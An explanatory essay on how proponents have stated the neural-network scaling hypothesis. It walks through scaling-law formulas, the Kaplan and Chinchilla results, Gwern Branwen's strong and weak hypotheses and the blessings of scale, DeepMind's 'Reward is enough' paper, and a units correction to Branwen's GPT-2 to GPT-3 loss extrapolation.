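# How proponents have stated the scaling hypothesis, from the blessings of scale to the Big Blob of Compute

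## Background: loss, compute and four questions

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple learning systems become generally intelligent when people make them large enough and train them on enough data with enough computing power. It concerns neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots. Its proponents usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Interest in the idea grew after May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model ten times larger than almost any before it. Essayists, scientists and company heads have since stated the hypothesis in ways that sound alike. Some wordings commit the speaker to little more than a curve that engineers have measured many times, while others are forecasts of how far machine intelligence can go, which is much harder to measure.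 Readers need some vocabulary and one formula to tell them apart.

### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result on. Those weights are the network's parameters. GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion of them. A network's architecture is how its units are connected. GPT-3 is a transformer, a design in which each position in a text can draw directly on earlier positions. Recurrent networks, such as the older LSTM, instead process a text in order and keep a running memory.

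Training starts from random parameters. The network makes a prediction, an algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and the cycle repeats many times. The objective function defines what counts as an improvement. In pretraining, the first stage for a language model, the objective is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, which companies usually apply afterwards, the model attempts a task, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The classic scaling laws come from models trained on prediction, so the claim that reinforcement learning scales just as smoothly needs separate evidence.

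Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a language model, it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, measured on text that researchers kept out of training. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. If that probability were always one in ten, the loss would be 2.30, and if it were always one, the loss would be zero.

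Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The usual unit in this literature is the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which by that estimate took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations, or some 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

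### The formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. The version for compute is

L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from actual training runs. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), gives the constants for GPT-3 and its smaller siblings: a = 2.57 and b = 0.048, with C in petaflop/s-days. Putting in GPT-3's own 3,640 gives a loss of about 1.73.

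The exponent b matters most. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.048), or 0.967, a fall of about 3%. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.895, a fall of about 10%. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute. These ratios are the same from any starting point on the curve.

Optimists can point to the regularity of the improvement, which let Branwen extend the curve to a hypothetical successor of GPT-3. But each equal reduction in loss requires multiplying the resources, which supports the pessimists. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later turned this pattern into a rule relating intelligence to the logarithm of resources. The formula also applies only if developers use the compute sensibly. Kaplan's team found that returns diminish if either the model or the dataset grows while the other stays fixed.

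Taken literally, the formula also says that enough compute would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. That cannot be right for text. After the words "my favourite colour is", no amount of intelligence pins down the next one. Kaplan and colleagues said as much, and noted that their trends had to level off eventually. Some later fits therefore add a floor, a constant that no model can get below. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the form

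L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, which they identified with the entropy of natural text, its built-in unpredictability. The A term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the B term is the penalty for training it on limited data. Only these two terms shrink with scale.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants and put the floor, E, at 1.82. On these estimates, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann's team trained has a predicted loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 lies above the floor. Ten times more compute, split evenly between size and data, would remove about a third of that 0.16, which would lower the total loss by less than 3%. Whether that is a small or a large improvement depends on how much it adds to the model's abilities, which the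 formula doesn't measure.

Estimates of the floor also vary with the statistical method and the dataset. Hoffmann's team originally put E at 1.69, which left about 0.23 still to gain at the same point. Correcting the statistics reduced that gain by nearly a third. The fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), on a different collection of web text, gives a floor of about 1.87.

### What the scaling studies measured

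Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu carried out the first broad survey of scaling in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data and plotted error against the amount used. In all four fields the error followed a power law, the same kind of curve as the formula for compute. Theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents mostly fell between 0.07 and 0.35, with language among the slowest to improve. Changing the architecture moved the whole curve up or down but left its steepness almost unchanged. The team expected every curve to flatten eventually at an irreducible level of error, though none of their real applications had reached that point.

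Kaplan's team studied transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on web text. They found separate power laws relating loss to parameters, data and compute, with exponents of about 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050. Making a network deeper or wider while keeping its parameter count fixed changed the loss by only a few percent. They recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. This recommendation shaped the next two years, and GPT-3 followed it. Brown and colleagues reported that the compute trend continued for two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations.

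The recipe turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to the parameters smaller as training goes on. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, however much data the run was supposed to represent, and this made short training look worse than it is. Kaplan's models were also mostly much smaller. To test the new rule, Hoffmann's team used the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test they ran.

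Since then the equal-growth rule has held up better than the constants behind it. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from one of the paper's graphs and found that the published formula did not fit them. It did not fit because the original team had rounded the constants too coarsely and, as that team confirmed, the fitting software had stopped too early. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with Hoffmann's two other methods and the ratio used for Chinchilla.

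*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why the ratio barely changes with compute. The best number of tokens per parameter scales as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), and the estimates of α and β are nearly equal, so the exponent is close to zero. Developers now deliberately depart from the ratio. It minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users may do better to train a small model on far more data than the ratio recommends.

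Recent work supports the general shape of the curve but gives reason for caution in extrapolating it far. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used ordinary next-token models as a baseline and found that they still followed approximate power laws in compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula closely matches the data it was fitted to, but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens.

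There is also no agreed explanation of why the curves exist. Kaplan's team called the scaling with model size and compute "especially mysterious", and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the question as open. One attempt at an answer, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), predicts the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text: how much each extra word of context helps predict the next one, and how much data a model needs to detect the link between words a given distance apart. The prediction matched small transformers trained on Wikipedia articles. If the approach holds at larger scale, it would explain why loss falls, but not what a model can do at a given loss.

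### Four questions

None of these teams concluded that AGI would follow from their curves. The scaling hypothesis requires further steps, and proponents differ in which ones they take. Four questions help distinguish their positions.

*Does the statement predict loss or abilities?* The scaling law predicts loss, so anyone who forecasts a particular ability is relying on more than the law. Brown's team found that lower loss brought consistent gains across a wide range of language tasks, although GPT-3 still struggled with some tests of inference and reading comprehension. But lower loss doesn't guarantee improvement on every task. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large standard collection, and it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Yet it did worse than Gopher in four of those subjects, including formal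 logic and college mathematics. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) uses a second fitted curve to predict task performance from loss, and that curve describes an average over many tasks. Kaplan's team had already warned that smooth progress in loss might hide "qualitative changes in capability".

*How general is the result meant to be?* A claim about scale might cover only next-word prediction, or every kind of data, or reinforcement learning as well, or intelligence in general. Hestness's team found power laws in four fields, but the exponent differed in each, so progress may be faster in some fields than in others even if the pattern holds in all of them.

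*Does the architecture matter?* The evidence supports more than one answer. Depth and width hardly mattered in Kaplan's transformers, but the LSTMs in the same study did worse than the transformers on tokens late in a passage, where a good prediction depends on a long stretch of earlier text. Even an architecture that only shifts the curve can be valuable. With GPT-3's exponent, a design that lowered the loss by 5% at every scale would have the same effect as almost tripling the compute. Someone who says that architecture is a detail may mean that any network will do, or only that the search can stop once someone finds one that scales.

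*Is scale enough, or only needed?* Most people in the field would grant that very capable systems take a great deal of compute. The claim that scale is enough is much stronger, because it implies that nothing else important remains to be invented. Scaling studies are poorly suited to testing this claim because they vary scale while holding the training objective and the kind of data fixed. They can show how loss changes with scale, but not whether AGI also requires a different objective, another kind of data or an idea nobody has had yet.

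## The blessings of scale and the strong and weak hypotheses (2020)

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in the months after GPT-3 appeared, Gwern Branwen argued that the smooth scaling curves and GPT-3's new abilities together reveal where general intelligence comes from. The scaling teams had not drawn this conclusion. His essay combines reports of what large networks had done, a guess at why they did it, and a forecast of what larger ones would do. A reader can accept the reports and still doubt the guess or the forecast.

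### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. OpenAI had changed little else about the design. Branwen had expected the next model to have about 100 billion parameters, and the results of other large language models had made him suspect that the curve would start to bend by that size. GPT-3 was much larger and still stayed on the curve.

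He cared more about how people could use it. Until then, a developer who wanted a language model to do a new task usually trained it further on thousands of examples. A GPT-3 user could instead type an instruction and a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model would continue the pattern with no change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning and considered it a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

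In one test that shows the effect, they put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of common words, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original word. GPT-3 solved 8% of these when given only an instruction, 45% with one example, and 67% with a hundred. Smaller models gained much less from extra examples. The team thought it unlikely that such an artificial task occurred in the training text, so GPT-3 seems to have learned it from the examples in the prompt. But no model of any size could unscramble a word spelled backwards.

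Brown's team left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one it has seen in training. Branwen more boldly wrote that the model had "learned to learn". The difference affects how far anyone should extrapolate, because the training text limits what a user can get out of a model that only recalls skills from training, while a model that learns new tasks has no such obvious limit.

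Most researchers were unimpressed at first. Branwen recalled two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the common view was that OpenAI had spent a colossal sum on moderate gains in test scores. He partly agreed about the scores. In 2020 he had written that nothing in the standard benchmarks would lead anyone to expect GPT-3's jokes or its mostly working computer code, and he had urged readers to look at samples of its output instead. Part of his case is therefore hard to check, because people differ in what impresses them and whoever presents samples has usually chosen them.

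### The blessings of scale

Branwen thought that deep learning often reverses the usual pattern in research, where small problems are easy and large ones are hard. He gave the name "blessings of scale" to the observation that networks become more stable, more general and more capable as the model, the data and the task grow. Training tends to become stable first, then the network generalizes, and then it starts to meta-learn. *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists dozens of cases.

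His example of stability is OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, each adjustment to the network averages over a batch of experience. Small batches give a noisy estimate of which way to adjust the parameters, which makes training unstable. OpenAI Five's training became stable once each batch held millions of items.

He cited CoinRun and Procgen, video games in which software generates the levels, as examples of generalization. An agent that trains on hundreds of levels learns each one individually and gets worse at all the others, but with thousands of levels, it begins to handle ones it has never seen. A researcher who stopped at a few hundred levels would reasonably conclude that the method doesn't work.

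Meta-learning appeared in Dactyl, OpenAI's robotic hand. OpenAI trained its recurrent network in simulation under millions of randomly varied conditions. The network learned to test its surroundings at the start of each run and store the results in its running memory, although nobody had designed it to. Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind had seen something similar in his own reinforcement-learning agents, whatever architecture he used. He said that if a system has memory and trains on a series of related tasks, "you can't avoid this happening."

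Some blessings of scale don't show up in the score developers watch. Branwen noticed that large image classifiers could level off on their original task, where most of the remaining errors came from wrong labels in the data, but keep improving on other tasks.

"Scale" means several things in these cases. OpenAI Five needed bigger batches. The CoinRun agents and Dactyl needed more varied experience, and network size was hardly a factor. GPT-3 is the only case in which OpenAI enlarged the model, the data and the compute together. Citing the blessings of scale as proof that bigger networks are better therefore leaves out about half of the observation.

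Branwen also didn't survey systems that grew and failed to improve, so his cases show that the blessings are common but not that they are universal. And no one had a formula for the blessings like the one for loss. Nobody could have calculated in advance that CoinRun would take thousands of levels, and Branwen knew of no one who had predicted, with numbers, the size at which GPT-3's abilities would appear.

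### Why a bigger network might learn the rule

Larger networks generalize better even though they have more room to memorize. Branwen offered an explanation based on several lines of research that he described as heavily debated. He pictured a large network as containing a vast number of small sub-models, each predicting the data in a different way. Some have memorized examples, others rely on superficial cues, and a few encode a real rule. The network's output is something like an average over all of them, so the quirks of the sub-models that memorized tend to cancel out, leaving the network with a bias toward simple solutions.

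A simple solution can still be a bad one. Branwen writes that "neural nets are lazy", by which he means that training finds memorized answers and shallow cues first because they are the quickest to learn. If the dataset is small, they are also good enough, and training ends there. In his example, a network sees thousands of photographs each of dogs and cats. It can learn to detect each animal separately without learning anything they have in common, and what it has learned will then not help it with ferrets.

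More data could change this, and arithmetic is an example. Branwen guessed that a network could store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that the general method of addition would take up. If the training text contained only sums of numbers below 100, a lookup table would need just 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries and would take less space than the method. Each extra digit makes the table a hundred times larger, so numbers below 100,000 would need ten billion entries, while the method stays almost the same size. Once the text contains enough sums of enough sizes, a sub-model that adds will predict better than any table that fits in the network. Branwen expected the change to come suddenly, after which the simplest sub-model that fits the data "just is arithmetic".

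He explained meta-learning in the same way. Internet text contains an enormous number of small, slightly different tasks. Storing a separate solution for each takes more capacity than learning a general procedure for working out the task from the text so far. He supposed that GPT-2 was too small or had trained too briefly to learn such a procedure.

Brown and colleagues had tested arithmetic on 2,000 random problems of each type, with worked examples in the prompt. Their addition results allow a rough check. The second column gives the size of the lookup table needed for perfect memorization.

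| Addition of numbers with up to | Possible sums | 13-billion-parameter model | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 10 thousand | about half right | 100% |
| 3 digits | 1 million | under 10% | 80.2% |
| 4 digits | 100 million | under 10% | about 25% |
| 5 digits | 10 billion | under 10% | about 10% |

The jump between the two models fits Branwen's idea of a sudden change. GPT-3 was also not simply reciting answers from its training data. When the team searched that data for their three-digit problems, they found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 often made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, the sort of error that comes from attempting the calculation.

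However, the search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it would have missed any others. And a model that had fully learned to add should not fall from 100% to 10% as the numbers get longer. Branwen blamed part of this drop on the way GPT-3 receives text, in chunks that don't line up with single digits. He reported that just adding commas to the numbers markedly improved its five-digit addition. The most I would conclude from the scores is that GPT-3 had probably learned part of the method. Test scores can't show whether sub-models had competed inside it, as Branwen described.

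If his explanation is right, a network needs data varied enough to make memorizing hard. A larger network trained on the same ten thousand sums would just memorize the answers.

### The strong hypothesis

Branwen called this forecast the strong scaling hypothesis. Once people find a scalable architecture, he wrote, they can simply train ever larger networks, and ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge as "the easiest way to optimize for all the tasks & data". He compared this with the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up version of other primates' brains.

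The sentence opens with a condition that later versions of the idea often leave out. Branwen used "scalable architecture" to mean one that, like the brain, uses much the same structure throughout. His examples were self-attention, the transformer's central mechanism, and convolutions, the standard building block of image networks. Both already existed, so he considered the condition met by 2020. He even thought that recurrent networks would probably have worked in place of GPT-3's transformer, though with much more compute, and that the transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency. On that view, the architecture affects how much compute intelligence requires but has little effect on whether it can be achieved. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, did worse than transformers in Kaplan's study, which gives some reason to doubt this.

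The condition also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because the only sure way to find out whether an architecture is scalable is to scale it. If a large network stopped improving, a defender could reply that it was the wrong kind of network. The claim becomes testable when someone commits to an architecture, such as the transformer, and says what it should achieve.

The words "all the tasks & data" also matter because, on this account, abilities emerge only when they help with the training. In an appendix to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen wrote that a network that models only the orbit of Pluto doesn't need the concept of an agent pursuing a goal, but one that models many different physical systems might develop it, even if its data contained no people or animals. Treating a system as if it were trying to minimize some quantity is often a shortcut to the right prediction. (Physicists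 do the same when they work out the path of light by finding the quickest route.) He admitted that he didn't know how many systems it would take.

Branwen did not think a bigger GPT would be enough. On whether GPT is part of AGI, he wrote, "Not the whole picture, but a big part." He borrowed an image from the AI scientist Yann LeCun, in which learning from raw data is the cake, learning from labeled examples is the frosting and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. GPT-3 showed that learning from raw data was progressing. Branwen wondered whether it would set off an arms race toward a transformer 100 times larger, trained on 100 times more data, including video and robotics, and used as the core of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks. He added the note "Roughly, yes" to that passage in October 2025.

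So the strong hypothesis claims that almost no fundamental ideas are still missing, not that predicting text is all there is to intelligence. If next-word prediction could never learn some things, that would be a problem for the narrower claim about text, which Branwen didn't make here, although he did argue at length that text prediction could go very far.

Much of Branwen's supporting evidence is historical. Around 1981, Peter Norvig, then a graduate student and later a research director at Google, tried to train a neural network on a real problem. He ran it overnight and for another day, then gave up because it still hadn't worked. Branwen estimated that the attempt used about as much computation as a 2020 graphics chip performs in a millisecond. He also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1998 expected computers that rival the human brain to become cheap enough for ordinary AI researchers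 in the 2020s. Branwen had dismissed such forecasts as numerology when he first encountered them in the 2000s, but wrote in 2020 that he had been wrong.

This history is good evidence that a lack of compute held neural networks back for decades. It is weaker evidence that compute is all they lack now, because removing one obstacle doesn't show that there are no others. Branwen also acknowledged that the hypothesis predicts little in detail. He extended GPT-3's curve by a factor of 1,000 in compute and got a loss of about 1.24, down from 1.73. He said he didn't know what a model with that loss would be able to do, and that as far as he could tell nobody else did either.

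### The weak hypothesis

DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, had more money and more researchers than OpenAI. Branwen asked why it hadn't built GPT-3 first. He answered that DeepMind held a different theory, which he called the weak scaling hypothesis. According to this theory, AGI requires people to find the right algorithms by reproducing the abilities of a mammalian brain module by module. The modules will be very large and need a lot of compute, but researchers still have to invent and tune each one.

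The name "weak hypothesis" is misleading, because a weaker claim usually follows from the stronger one. Here, if the strong hypothesis is true and the right architecture already exists, the weak one is false, because nobody needs to invent a brain's worth of algorithms. Both could also be false, if AGI depends on ideas that come from neither scaling nor the brain. A cautious version of the strong hypothesis would be something like "larger networks will bring many more abilities, though perhaps not all of them", which doesn't require any claim about modules.

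Both hypotheses hold that each component improves as it grows and that no special ingredient separates people from other animals. DeepMind, as Branwen described it, expected that once it had an AGI at the level of a rat, a human-level one would be "just more so". The hypotheses differ on how much people must invent before they can rely on growth, which leads to different ways of spending money. A laboratory that believes the strong hypothesis puts its compute into one enormous training run and waits to see what comes out. One that believes the weak hypothesis spreads its compute over many experiments to find algorithms, and expects few surprises until it assembles the parts. Branwen saw Agent57, DeepMind's elaborate system for playing Atari video games, as a typical product of the second plan, which he thought would take another decade or two if all went well.

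As he told it, OpenAI was betting the company on the first plan. It had set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for compute, and it hoped each impressive model would pay for the next. It had little to lose if the bet failed, because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach.

GPT-3 was evidence for OpenAI's side. Branwen thought every brain has to solve problems such as exploration, long-term memory and meta-learning, and GPT-3 did at least some meta-learning even though nobody had built a module for it. It also learned translation and arithmetic from the same training in text prediction. But it didn't explore, and it kept no memory between conversations, so someone at DeepMind could have concluded that GPT-3 was one good module and that others were still needed.

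### Did DeepMind hold this view?

Branwen attributed the weak hypothesis mainly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. He was less sure about another co-founder, Shane Legg, who had long based his forecasts of AGI on the growth of compute.

There is decent evidence of what Hassabis thought. Hodson's 2019 magazine article, *DeepMind and Google*, describes "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", the 2010 talk in which Hassabis first presented the company in public. Hassabis rejected both writing down the rules of thought by hand and copying the brain's physical wiring. He proposed to borrow the brain's methods, such as replaying experiences during sleep to extract general principles. That is close to Branwen's description, provided that "module by module" refers to functions and not to pieces of tissue. Sebastian Mallaby, in a passage reproduced in a 2026 *Book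 review* of his history of DeepMind, writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer judges that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result.

However, Hodson reports that DeepMind relied on vast amounts of computing power to make reinforcement learning work, and that AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, needed the equivalent of thousands of years of human play. Branwen allowed for this, saying that DeepMind would eagerly scale up a method once someone there had found one that worked.

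The best test of the attribution is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a paper by four DeepMind researchers. It proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as ways of maximizing reward. Its main example is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do that well, the squirrel has to recognize good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about them. Perception, planning, memory and social intelligence all come from this one goal, because the squirrel's world is complicated enough to require them. The goal can be almost anything. An agent that earned a point for every round pebble it collected might eventually have to understand tides, make tools and persuade people to help.

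The four researchers contrasted their hypothesis with the practice of giving each ability its own objective, and they argued that a single goal also solves the problem of fitting the abilities together. Earlier work on Go had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had struggled to combine them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned all of these as one skill, from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. Branwen had said that DeepMind was saving its surprises for the final assembly, but the approach in this paper does not involve assembling separate parts.

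But it isn't the strong scaling hypothesis either. Silver and colleagues didn't say how large the agent should be or guarantee how much experience it would need to learn. They called their main hypothesis "agnostic to the nature of the agent", and allowed that a good agent might need "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". They also doubted that a model like GPT-3 could become broadly intelligent from text alone, because people use language to achieve things, and no collection of text covers every situation in which someone will need it. They thought that learning from a fixed dataset works mainly for problems that the data already largely solves. For example, a record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester.

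Their position therefore shares the view of Branwen's strong hypothesis that many abilities emerge from one broad objective, but like his weak hypothesis, it leaves room for important algorithms that nobody has found. The paper doesn't establish company doctrine, since Hassabis was not an author and the four submitted it half a year after GPT-3 came out. It does show that Branwen generalized too broadly about DeepMind. His description fits Hassabis's program and the attitude Mallaby reports, but it is a poor fit for some of DeepMind's senior researchers.

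Critics of *Reward is enough* mostly attacked its choice of objective. *Reward is not enough* (2022) traced the idea to behaviorism and to the economists' picture of people as pure maximizers, and called reinforcement learning an incomplete framework for both natural and artificial intelligence. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023) objected that intelligence involves weighing conflicting goals, which a single number handles poorly. *Reward is enough* had partly anticipated this, noting that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals. That works if the designer can fix the weights in advance, which is difficult when goals conflict. Neither objection bears much on scale, since both would apply to a small agent as much as to a huge one.

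### How Branwen graded the blessings

By May 2022 the contrast between the companies had largely disappeared. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, were now prioritizing scaling. Among the results he named were Chinchilla and Gato, a single DeepMind network that handled many tasks, including games and robotics. He said the scaling curves had not bent and the blessings of scale kept appearing. He had once been keen on software that searches automatically for better architectures, but later decided that researchers would have done better to spend the compute on scaling up a standard model.

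He then listed his predictions, and in 2025 he added notes on how they had turned out. He said his most important mistake was thinking that big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT then set off a rush to do so. His grades for the blessings themselves were mixed.

He had predicted that the largest image models would become robust to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. In 2025 he judged the prediction "not yet proven". He said researchers had abandoned the question, partly because the field had turned to small models. The prediction is therefore untested, not refuted, but five years after the essay it can't count as support.

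His expectations about architecture held up less well. In 2022 he was following the progress of networks made only of plain, fully connected layers, without the attention mechanism of transformers. He suspected that differences between architectures would matter little at scale, so developers might as well use the simplest. In 2025 he still found this plausible and thought such networks surprisingly competitive in research, but he conceded that they "have remained distinctly inferior" and that nobody used them in practice. This counts against his more casual remarks that almost any network would do, but not against the strong hypothesis as he defined it, which requires a scalable architecture.

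The remaining case is continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training without losing old skills. Branwen had predicted that large models would simply develop this ability if developers kept training them on new data. In his later note, he wrote that scaling research continued to support this strongly, but that developers were not yet using it. Hassabis, by contrast, named continual learning in an interview published by CMSWire as an example of the "one or two more big breakthroughs" that AGI may need.

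## The 2020 argument from prediction loss to understanding

The strong hypothesis is about neural networks in general. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also contains a narrower argument, about text alone, for why a model that only learns to predict the next word should end up understanding what it reads. Branwen called this the pretraining thesis. He already knew the argument before GPT-3, and it had never convinced him. His version comes down to five premises:

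1. People leave traces of what they know in what they write. Ordinary text depends on logic, cause and effect, history, and the fact that objects go on existing when nobody is looking at them.
2. A model lowers its loss by finding patterns in text, and it finds the common, easy ones first.
3. Once it has learned the easy patterns, most of its remaining errors come from a lack of knowledge or reasoning.
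4. People predict text better than models because they understand it. A model that predicted every passage as well as a person does would have to understand it too.
5. Developers can push the loss down that far with larger models, more text and more compute.

The first four premises describe an ideal predictor. The fifth is about what engineers can achieve at a price someone will pay, and it doesn't follow from the others.

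### The ladder of bits per character

Branwen described the course of training as a series of falling losses, measured in bits per character. This is the same loss as before, except that the logarithm has base 2 and the average is over characters instead of tokens. A model that gives the right character a probability of one half has a loss of one bit on that character, while a model that gives equal probability to all 256 possible bytes has a loss of eight bits.

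| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| about 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation and plurals |
| under 3 | Which words tend to appear together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| about 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and genres, so that a few sentences in a row sound human |
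| about 0.7 | What people achieve, according to Branwen |

Branwen said the numbers were only illustrative. He based them on watching small recurrent networks learn to predict text one character at a time. An earlier estimate of human performance came from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1951 asked people to guess the next character of a text and estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Branwen quotes a 2011 paper that compared this range with the 1.46 bits per character of a program that only counted sequences of characters. At the upper end of Shannon's range, everything people know about language and the world would improve on that program by less than 0.2 bits per character.

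Branwen's pronoun example shows how a mistake any reader would notice at once can barely change the loss. A sentence begins "Janelle ate some ice cream, because", and the model must choose between "he" and "she". If it has no grasp of gendered pronouns and guesses at random, the choice adds one bit to its loss. The whole sentence has 73 characters, so learning to pick "she" every time lowers the loss by 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character (Branwen says under 0.02). Mistakes that span longer passages add even less. When a story has a person alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, Branwen puts the increase at less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

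He concluded that "the last bits are deepest" and compared this with human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down the stairs, and such actions fill most of a life. People differ in rare choices, and one bad choice among millions can put someone in prison. An average over all their actions would hardly show these differences.

The example shows that a small change in loss can hide a large change in ability, but not that the remaining loss consists mostly of failures to understand. Some of it comes from surnames, dates, misspellings and the choice between synonyms. Saving one bit on a surname reduces the loss as much as saving one bit on a step of reasoning, so a model could keep lowering its loss for a long time by learning trivia.

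### Reworking the extrapolation

Branwen wanted to know how far down the ladder larger models would get. He gave GPT-2 a loss of about 3.3 and GPT-3 a loss of 1.73, and concluded that GPT-3 had halved the loss. His figure of 1.24 for 1,000 times the compute comes from the scaling formula:

2.57 × (3,640 × 1,000)^(−0.048) ≈ 1.24

That is a further fall of 28%, which he rounded to 30%. With only 100 times the compute, the lower end of his range, the formula gives a loss of 1.39. He asked what another 30% would bring, if halving the loss had brought so many new abilities.

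The halving comes from a mistake in units. GPT-2's perplexity was about 10, which means its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and Branwen used base 2 to get 3.3. But the GPT-3 curve continues the work of Kaplan's team, who used natural logarithms, which give 2.30. In matching units, the loss fell from 2.30 to 1.73, or by about 25%.

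The test sets also differ. GPT-2's figure comes from WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI measured GPT-3's on text held out from GPT-3's training mixture, which was mostly filtered web pages, with books and Wikipedia added. Some text is harder to predict, so even the corrected 25% may partly reflect the different test sets. The two models split text into tokens in the same way, so tokenization doesn't distort the comparison.

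Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) provide a better comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *The Pile*. They assembled 22 collections of text and measured each model's loss on them in bits per byte, which for English is nearly the same as bits per character. The loss fell 31% overall, from 1.0468 for the largest GPT-2 to 0.7177 for GPT-3. It fell 32% on the collection most like WebText, but the fall varied widely with the material and was 66% on computer code and only 17% on a set of mathematics exercises.

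Their conversion rate of 0.29335 tokens per byte also lets us place Branwen's figures on his own ladder, but only roughly, because the rate is an average for their text, not his.

| | Nats (natural-log units) per token | Bits per token | Bits per byte, converted | Bits per byte, as Gao and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
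| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | 1.24 | 1.80 | 0.53 | – |

The close agreement for GPT-3 is partly luck, but it supports reading 1.73 as a value in natural-log units. If 1.73 were already in bits, the converted figure would be 0.51, which is lower than GPT-3's score on any of the 22 collections.

Correcting the units makes Branwen's question about the next model more pressing. On his figures, the next step would have been much smaller than the last (30% after 50%). On the corrected figures, the two are about the same size, so someone impressed by the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had reason to expect a similar improvement. But his formula sets no floor on the loss. Hoffmann's team later estimated a floor of 1.69 for its own text, well above 1.24. Their text and tokens were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but extending the curve straight over three orders of magnitude was probably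 too optimistic.

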